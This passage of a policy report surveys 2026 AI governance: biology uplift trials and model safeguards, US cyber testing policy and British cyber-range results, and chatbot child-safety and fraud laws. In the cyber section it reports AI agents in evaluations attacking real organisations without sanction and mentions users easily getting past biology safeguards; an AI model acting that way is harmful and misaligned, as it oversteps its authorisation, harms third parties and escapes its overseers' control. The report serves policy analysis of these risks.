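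Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the second threshold. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. They criticised it for making optimistic plans and presenting guesses as figures. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did modestly better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's test results. In one planning exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these assessments, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its conclusion.

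Anthropic now sells the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). At launch, Fable's filters sent questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledged that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Virology and toxicology remained off limits.

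Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways past its filters and guards the model's weights against theft. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of questions from users it has flagged as high-risk. Such measures posed little obstacle in 2025, when 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

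### The dispute over the risk

Sceptics argue that biology is a craft, and that a written protocol can't teach someone to notice when cells look unhealthy. The popularity of YouTube among Hong and colleagues' participants supports this view. But more than half of the participants without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Hands-on skill is therefore a barrier, but a lower one than the overall failure rate suggests.

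Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and ingredients, all of which a terrorist would have to find without attracting attention. They also broke the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The trial's success rates are therefore a poor estimate of anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 0.5 chance of making a sound plan, a 0.1 chance of getting the materials and a 0.05 chance of doing the laboratory work. An attack needs all three, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. An AI that guaranteed a sound plan would raise this to 1 in 200. If better controls then cut the chance of getting the materials to 0.01, it would fall to 1 in 2,000. The sceptics are right that the later steps limit what a chatbot can add. The reply is that a doubling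 still matters when the harm is a pandemic and many people might try, and that AI may help with more than planning. For example, Anthropic tests whether its models can design orders that would get past DNA manufacturers' checks.

Choosing a comparison group is harder than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues' novices beat the experts, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The extra time could explain part of the novices' advantage over the experts, but not their lead over other novices without AI. It is also unclear which tools now count as ordinary. The model that tied with Beam on the virology test came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its main models for anyone to download. A new commercial model might add very little compared with a free one of similar ability. However,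 a company could use that argument to excuse every release, because each model would look harmless beside the one before it while the total help available kept growing.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviews how far biosecurity tests are from estimating actual danger. A multiple-choice test rewards a model for recognising good advice, and its questions use terms that a novice wouldn't know. According to EconoTimes, Britain's AI Security Institute also found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a laboratory design from start to finish.

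A trial that poorly matches a real attack can also understate the danger. The METR post points out that volunteers may be slow to learn how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks and could use better tools. Trials of novices are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's errors. Anthropic's testers saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each starts much closer to success. METR's author wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run.

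Current models probably give novices some help with laboratory work, but nobody has measured how much. The models available in 2025 are unlikely to have had a large effect, but the faults that limited them have since become less common.

### Which rules the evidence supports

Limits on access to the most capable commercial models are easy to defend on this evidence, because a company can tighten or loosen them as it learns more. Anthropic, for example, cut its biology blocks by 85%. The drawback is that legitimate researchers must put up with refusals or apply for permission. The limits also don't apply to models that people can download and run themselves. Users can strip out those models' safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies whatever it learns later, so its last chance to control access is when it decides whether to publish.

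The case for synthesis screening depends least on evidence about AI. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen, which protects the public whether the customer's instructions came from a chatbot, a library or a university course. Screening addresses the materials step in the chain above, so it would still help if every safeguard on every model failed. It would do much less against a government that can make its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. According to that analysis, controls on information and materials may stop lone attackers, but state programmes mostly have to be deterred.

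The case for testing models before release is stronger than it was two years ago, but a law can't practically require a full trial for every model. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, and companies released four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Money is less of a problem, since the trial cost $1.9 million. METR's author suggests quick tests for each model, with laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are informative. Safeguards take months to build, so they should be ready before a trial shows they are needed. This schedule works only if a company can still restrict a model after releasing it.

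Broad oversight of frontier models is harder to justify on biological risk alone. The evidence supports giving officials the power to see and check companies' test results, because companies now decide for themselves whether their models have crossed thresholds that the companies wrote. It doesn't support a general licensing requirement for large models, and a rule based on model size would miss small specialised biology models. Uplift trials measure only misuse, so they give legislators little reason to regulate a model that a company doesn't release.

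## Cyberattacks as a harm and a strategic capability

A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital fix them, a criminal exploit them, or an intelligence agency use them to spy. This makes cyberattacks the hardest AI risk to warn governments about without also advertising AI as a source of national power. American policy in 2026 is the best test so far of whether that can be done.

The Trump administration began the year opposed to most AI regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes its earlier approach as rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order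 14409, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces directly to Mythos.

### What the order does

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is a three-page text on cybersecurity. It never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

The first part, on defence, gave agencies 30 days to make protecting military, intelligence and civilian government networks a top priority. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would look for software flaws together and distribute patches. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including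 the most capable AI models where appropriate.

The second part required the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop, within 60 days, a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". California and New York instead base their thresholds on the computing used in training. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

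A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and a separate clause rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

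The order doesn't settle what happens if the government finds a serious problem and the company disagrees. As the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out, the company could apparently release the model anyway, though it would have reason to fear the consequences.

### A shorter review and a secret framework

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. Little else changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a leaked draft. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had "lost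 the war" despite delaying the order.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order makes the test classified but doesn't require the government to keep the framework secret. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

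Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the National Cyber Director told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of advanced models.

The administration was already restricting models by other means. On June 12, before the classified test could have existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access as a result. The Brennan Center attributes the decision to an apparent tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American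 Progress calls this de facto licensing, because OpenAI had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models. The clause against licensing limits what officials can do under one section of the order, but it doesn't protect a company from the government's other powers.

### What the British tests found

Because the American test is classified, the best public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to take over from start to finish.

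The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the April results. The range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

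The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no security staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the range too. A newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed an industrial range that no earlier model had finished, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts per version, Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six on the original range could be chance. The broader trend is harder to attribute to chance. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its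 estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded that pace too.

In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the range in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts without human help, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

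The conditions still favoured the attacker. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Although the models succeeded in all twelve attempts, their true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, which would still be alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

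The institute regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This makes it harder to treat cyberattacks simply as a harm, because a government can't easily ask companies to make models that are better at programming but worse at hacking. A test of the danger is therefore also a fair guide to which company is ahead.

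In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download, so a review of unreleased American models would not have stopped them.

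Such a review can give defenders time. The AI Security Institute found that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a 90-day review before release would give defenders roughly seven to ten months before a comparable model became free to download, and a 30-day review would give them five to eight. However, the institute warned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps on the same schedule.

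### When test agents attacked real companies

Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI described the cyber abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, it said Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face".

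During a routine evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack nobody had approved. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

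These incidents look more like early, limited cases of loss of control than typical misuse. The testers had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack those targets. However, the public accounts don't show that people were unable to stop the agents.

The White House finished its framework a few weeks after the first breaches, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes to "rogue agents". But the order was written for a different problem. Its criminal provisions target people who use AI to break into computers, and its test measures how well a model can hack, not whether it follows its instructions. The government's 30 days come shortly before release, when a company may already have been running the model internally for months. The classified framework could contain more than the order requires, but from what had leaked, it didn't seem to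 address many of the core concerns about AI safety, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website.

Still, the order gave staff with hacking expertise access to unreleased models. They could add a test for unsanctioned behaviour more easily than a government starting from nothing, but whether they have done so is secret.

### The cryptographic discoveries

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those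 standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2, three federal bodies announced that "American SI [super intelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They defend this kind of testing as best practice because it shows what a model can do before its release and gives defenders an early warning.

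A weakness like this in widely used cryptography endangers American secrets, but it might also let the NSA read foreign ones. The government gave up some of that advantage when it urged everyone to replace the affected systems, because foreign governments can read public warnings and switch too. The secrecy about details is harder to interpret because it keeps criminals from learning the methods but also leaves the knowledge with two companies and the officials they consult.

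The companies point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." This is a reason for banks to replace their cryptography quickly, but a general could also take it as a reason for American labs to stay ahead.

### Defence or race

Within six months of Mythos, the United States had sought early access to the best models and tried to keep them from rivals, as predicted in the argument about cyberattack warnings.

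On the defensive reading, this was a sensible response to a new threat. An administration that disliked regulation built a testing process, created a clearinghouse for patches and offered advanced tools to rural hospitals. It also delayed American products it considered risky, although this worked against its own goal of beating China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. A government that cared only about winning would have had little reason to withhold GPT-5.6 from American customers.

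The race reading starts from the order's stated purposes, which include "global AI dominance", protecting American technology from theft by adversaries, and a promise to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". In a memo days later, the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, work more closely with AI companies and guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The people deciding which models are dangerous work for an agency that could use them. On this reading, the government treats the best models as national assets, and the test is partly a way to make an inventory of them.

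Much of the evidence can't decide between these readings because both predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a purely defensive government would seek early access with a probability of 0.90 and a racing one with a probability of 0.95. Learning that a government sought early access then raises the odds of a race by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Classified tests and tighter security around model weights are equally uninformative. Better evidence comes from choices where a defender and a racer would part ways:

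| Choice | A defender would | A racer would | The United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do with flaws that AI finds | Tell the owners and help fix them | Keep some for its own operations | Set up a patching clearinghouse and urged a switch to new cryptography, but withheld details |
| Who gets models early | Favour utilities, hospitals and allies | Favour military and intelligence agencies | Named hospitals and utilities in the order, but published no criteria for partners |
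| Whether to delay its own country's models | Accept delays even if rivals gain | Restrict foreigners and speed up at home | Barred foreign nationals from two models and briefly delayed another for everyone |
| Where to put money and staff | Strengthen agencies that protect civilian networks | Strengthen agencies that attack or spy | Cut CISA's staff by a third and largely spared the NSA from steep cuts |
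| How to treat rivals | Seek limits that bind both sides | Seek a lasting lead | Made dominance a stated aim of the order |

The results are mixed. The response to the cryptographic weaknesses looks mostly defensive. The Brennan Center's staffing figures are better evidence of weak defences than of a plan to race, because the cuts to CISA began before Mythos and reflect politics that had little to do with AI. The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, which is long enough to fix some urgent flaws but too short to show that the government would give up a real lead.

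The cyber framing clearly did not hide AI's strategic value, and could hardly have done so, because officials could learn about that value from a working product, whatever words advocates chose. Although the order left out AGI, the idea was still present in government. By December, federal agencies were using the term "super intelligence" in a warning about encryption.

It is much less clear that the framing made a race worse. The administration already saw AI as a competition in which what matters most is who leads. After Mythos, the administration began to test models and sometimes delay them. A warning about cyberattacks may therefore add more caution than ambition in a government already committed to racing. But for governments that have not yet joined the race, the same warning could be the first good reason to want a frontier model of their own.

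Advocates who wanted a testing agency got a narrower process that covers only cyber ability, depends on voluntary access, and would end if a president revoked the order. Nobody outside can check its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the tests, and that the government's standards agency publish criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would also show whether early access is meant mainly for companies that run power grids and hospitals or for agencies that might attack such infrastructure elsewhere.

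## Fraud and child safety as grounds for AI law

Fraud and harm to children have little military value, and legislators act on them readily. California has passed, since late 2025, more than a dozen laws to protect children from technology, and bills on chatbots have cleared U.S. Senate committees without an opposing vote. An advocate who hopes to build AI oversight without talking about AGI might well start with these issues, though laws about scams and companion chatbots may not create the oversight that more capable systems would need.

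### Why legislators act on these harms

Unlike an engineered pandemic that hasn't happened, these harms have identifiable victims and families who can testify about them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a set of child-safety laws on September 10, 2026, Maria Raine came with a photograph of her son Adam, who died by suicide after a chatbot "coached" him, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026). McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots.

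Families can also sue, which puts pressure on companies before any new law passes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product liability claim over her son's death against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Social media companies have recently lost cases in New Mexico and California, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

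The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill on children's use of chatbots, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative America First Policy Institute among the bill's backers. It also lists Encode AI, which co-sponsored California's law on frontier models, so some advocates who worry about catastrophic risk already campaign on child safety.

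When a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, the company that built it is the obvious one to blame. Fraud is more like other misuse of AI, because there is always a scammer to blame.

Legislators sometimes talk about competition even on these issues. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, recommended the CHATBOT Act partly because it "helps ensure America leads the world" in responsible AI. But a rival country would gain no military advantage by copying parental controls.

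### Counting the harm

Official fraud figures are large but cover much more than AI-enabled fraud. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, a total that includes fake investments and stolen passwords whether or not the criminals used AI, and victims often can't tell if they did. The consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. To measure how much AI adds to fraud losses, researchers would have to subtract the losses that criminals would have caused without it.

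Deaths are even harder to attribute to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million teenagers use chatbots and one in 20,000 dies by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to AI. About 500 users would die each year even if chatbots had no effect, so counting these suicides can't show how many deaths chatbots caused or prevented. A transcript is much better evidence about a single case, because it shows what the chatbot told the child. Legislators don't need a national estimate to require companies to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm.

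### California's companion-chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Newsom signed it in October 2025. New York already had a companion chatbot law, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first with protections tailored to minors.

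The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, video game characters that discuss only the game, and most smart speakers.

Every operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users it is artificial. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

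The duties specific to minors apply only if an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so an operator that never learns a user's age escapes them. Tightening this standard would burden everyone else. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this objection to a federal bill in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). He argued that companies would have to work out which users are teenagers to avoid liability, probably from driver's licences, passports or facial scans.

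From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more distress, more users or better detection. The law also limits the report to the items it lists, so the office won't receive test results or transcripts.

Private lawsuits may matter more. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Suppose a platform failed to send a break reminder to 10,000 minors on ten occasions each. The company would owe $100 million if a court counted every missed reminder as a violation and every user proved an injury, though the injuries would be hard to prove.

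California has since gone further. Newsom signed 13 more laws in September 2026 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*), including limits on the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies are trying to shape such laws in other states too. McQue found that technology companies, including Google, were helping to write chatbot safety rules while seeking to exempt some of their key products. If general assistants were exempt, for example, the rules would not protect a teenager who treats one as a friend.

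### The bills in Congress

The leading federal bills have strong support, but none of the four below had become law by early October 2026.

| Bill | Main duties | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors; chatbots must disclose that they are not human or licensed professionals; criminal penalties for soliciting minors to self-harm | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April |
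| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts that parents control; parental consent for teenagers; the most protective settings by default | Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August |
| KIDS Act | "Reasonable policies" against listed harms; parental controls for chatbots, games and messaging | House passed it 267–117 in June |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | A duty of care requiring social media platforms to prevent certain harms to minors | Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August |

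Bereaved parents watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil liberties groups called the bill's wording too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The CHATBOT Act would also forbid companies to use minors' data for targeted advertising. It includes a study of chatbots' effects on children's mental health and a government audit of whether companies comply, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). The study and audit could produce some of the missing evidence about harm.

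The House and Senate disagree mainly about the duty of care. The House's KIDS Act would require platforms to adopt reasonable policies against dangers such as sexual exploitation, drug sales and threats of violence. The Senate's KOSA would require them to take reasonable care to prevent a longer list of harms, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. Senators who support KOSA have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Critics of KOSA reply that platforms would remove lawful posts about depression to avoid being blamed when a teenager becomes depressed, which would make the rule an unconstitutional limit on speech.

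A similar version of KOSA passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026), but it did not become law. The 2026 bill has 76 co-sponsors. Just before the October recess, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of both chambers still treated the duty of care as a red line. Nearly everyone in Congress agrees about the harm, but they have not agreed on who should be liable for it.

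### Laws against scams and impersonation

Many bills have targeted AI fraud, but few have become law. In February 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The bills aimed at scams had been introduced but had not advanced. One would ban the use of AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud and require callers to disclose AI voices, while another would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI.

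The NO FAKES Act moved faster. It would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised digital copies and require platforms to remove unlicensed AI replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Its supporters include musicians and actors as well as people worried about scams. In Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass".

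New fraud law is less necessary because fraud is already illegal, whatever tool the criminal uses. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. A new statute can add penalties and disclosure rules, but scammers who ignore the old law will probably ignore the new one too, especially if they are abroad. Most of the scam bills also place duties on the person who uses AI and none on the company that developed it, so the government would learn less about AI companies from them than from the chatbot laws.

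### The preemption fight

The strongest sign of these harms' political weight came when Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Negotiators cut it to five years, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Blackburn had negotiated the five-year version with Cruz but abandoned it, arguing that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own, such as KOSA.

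Concern about child safety helped defeat the moratorium, but the margin makes its influence look larger than it was. Governors and state attorneys general also objected to losing their power to regulate AI in general, and senators have little reason to go on record supporting a measure that is clearly going to fail.

President Trump tried again to override state AI laws in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told officials to draft a federal law preempting them. The draft had to leave lawful state child-safety protections alone. Even an administration hostile to state AI rules did not want to be seen attacking them. The order applied this exemption only to the proposed law, not to the lawsuits.

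An exemption for child safety does not protect state laws on frontier models, and may make them easier to override. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026, would block for three years any state law that specifically regulates how companies develop AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect frontier laws most, such as those in California and New York. Laws on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve, although a chatbot law that required changes to training might not survive. For instance, a company can add the break reminders that SB 243 requires to a finished product, but might have to retrain a model to stop it from discussing self-harm in dangerous ways.

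Lawmakers can therefore trade child-safety rules for other provisions. Roll Call reported in June that Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that would combine KOSA and deepfake protections with preemption of some state AI laws. An advocate who supported such a package for its child-safety rules could help remove a state's frontier law. The KIDS Act avoids this problem on its own subject. Representative Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final version, called it "a floor, not the ceiling" because states could still pass stricter laws.

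### What a frontier regulator could reuse

Most of these laws apply when a company offers a product to the public. Consumer agencies, state attorneys general and courts enforce them, and some of the skills these enforcers develop would be useful for overseeing frontier models. An investigator who has questioned an AI company about a child's death knows which logs it keeps, who approves a release and how to check what an engineer says. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal messages and safety tests, which would help officials learn what to ask for.

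Court rulings can also carry over to other kinds of harm. When a judge accepts that a chatbot's maker must take care in designing it, later plaintiffs can cite that ruling in cases about different harms. But Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no appeal court has ruled on that claim. If a higher court decided that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, developers could likewise cite that decision against other limits on what their models may produce.

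This kind of law leaves out much of frontier oversight. SB 243 does not make companies test for dangerous abilities before release, and its duties concern the people who use a chatbot. A company that trained a model and ran it only for its own researchers would have no companion users to protect and no referrals to report. Officials at a suicide prevention office would have no reason to learn how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. The law could cover a small company running an old model but not the most capable system in the country.

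Liability also works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would have only a twentieth of the incentive it needs to prevent the disaster. The possible damages from a defective companion chatbot are usually well within what a large company can pay, so lawsuits can be a much better deterrent.

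### Whether child safety delays broader rules

Some advocates hope that child-safety laws will lead to broader AI laws, as politicians learn about AI and get used to regulating it. Others fear that these laws will use up the time available and let politicians tell voters that they have dealt with AI.

The clearest evidence of competition for time comes from the Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Cruz cancelled a session on AI legislation, planned for before the August 2026 recess, to focus on child safety. The committee approved four child-safety bills in early August. By September, Cruz was negotiating with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill on catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats. Child safety seems to have delayed that work by weeks or months without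 replacing it. The delay had also achieved little by early October, since KOSA and the CHATBOT Act were not yet law.

The September talks offer some support for the more hopeful view. Senate aides described a duty of care that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes, and a government power to block unsafe models. KOSA, which Cruz had just taken through his committee, uses the same legal idea to protect minors. But the duty of care is centuries old, and senators could have borrowed it from many other areas of law.

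Broader AI bills have often come before child safety bills, which counts against the idea that child safety led to them. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on testing advanced AI in September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act. California enacted its frontier law two weeks before SB 243. New York did pass its companion law first, but only by months. These cases fit better with the explanation that concern about AI rose generally and led the same politicians to work on several harms at once.

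California also shows that a legislature can pass both kinds of law in one session. This is harder in Congress, because the Senate Commerce Committee handles both subjects and floor time is scarce. A fight over social media companies' duty of care can therefore delay a bill about bioweapons, even when the same senators support both measures.

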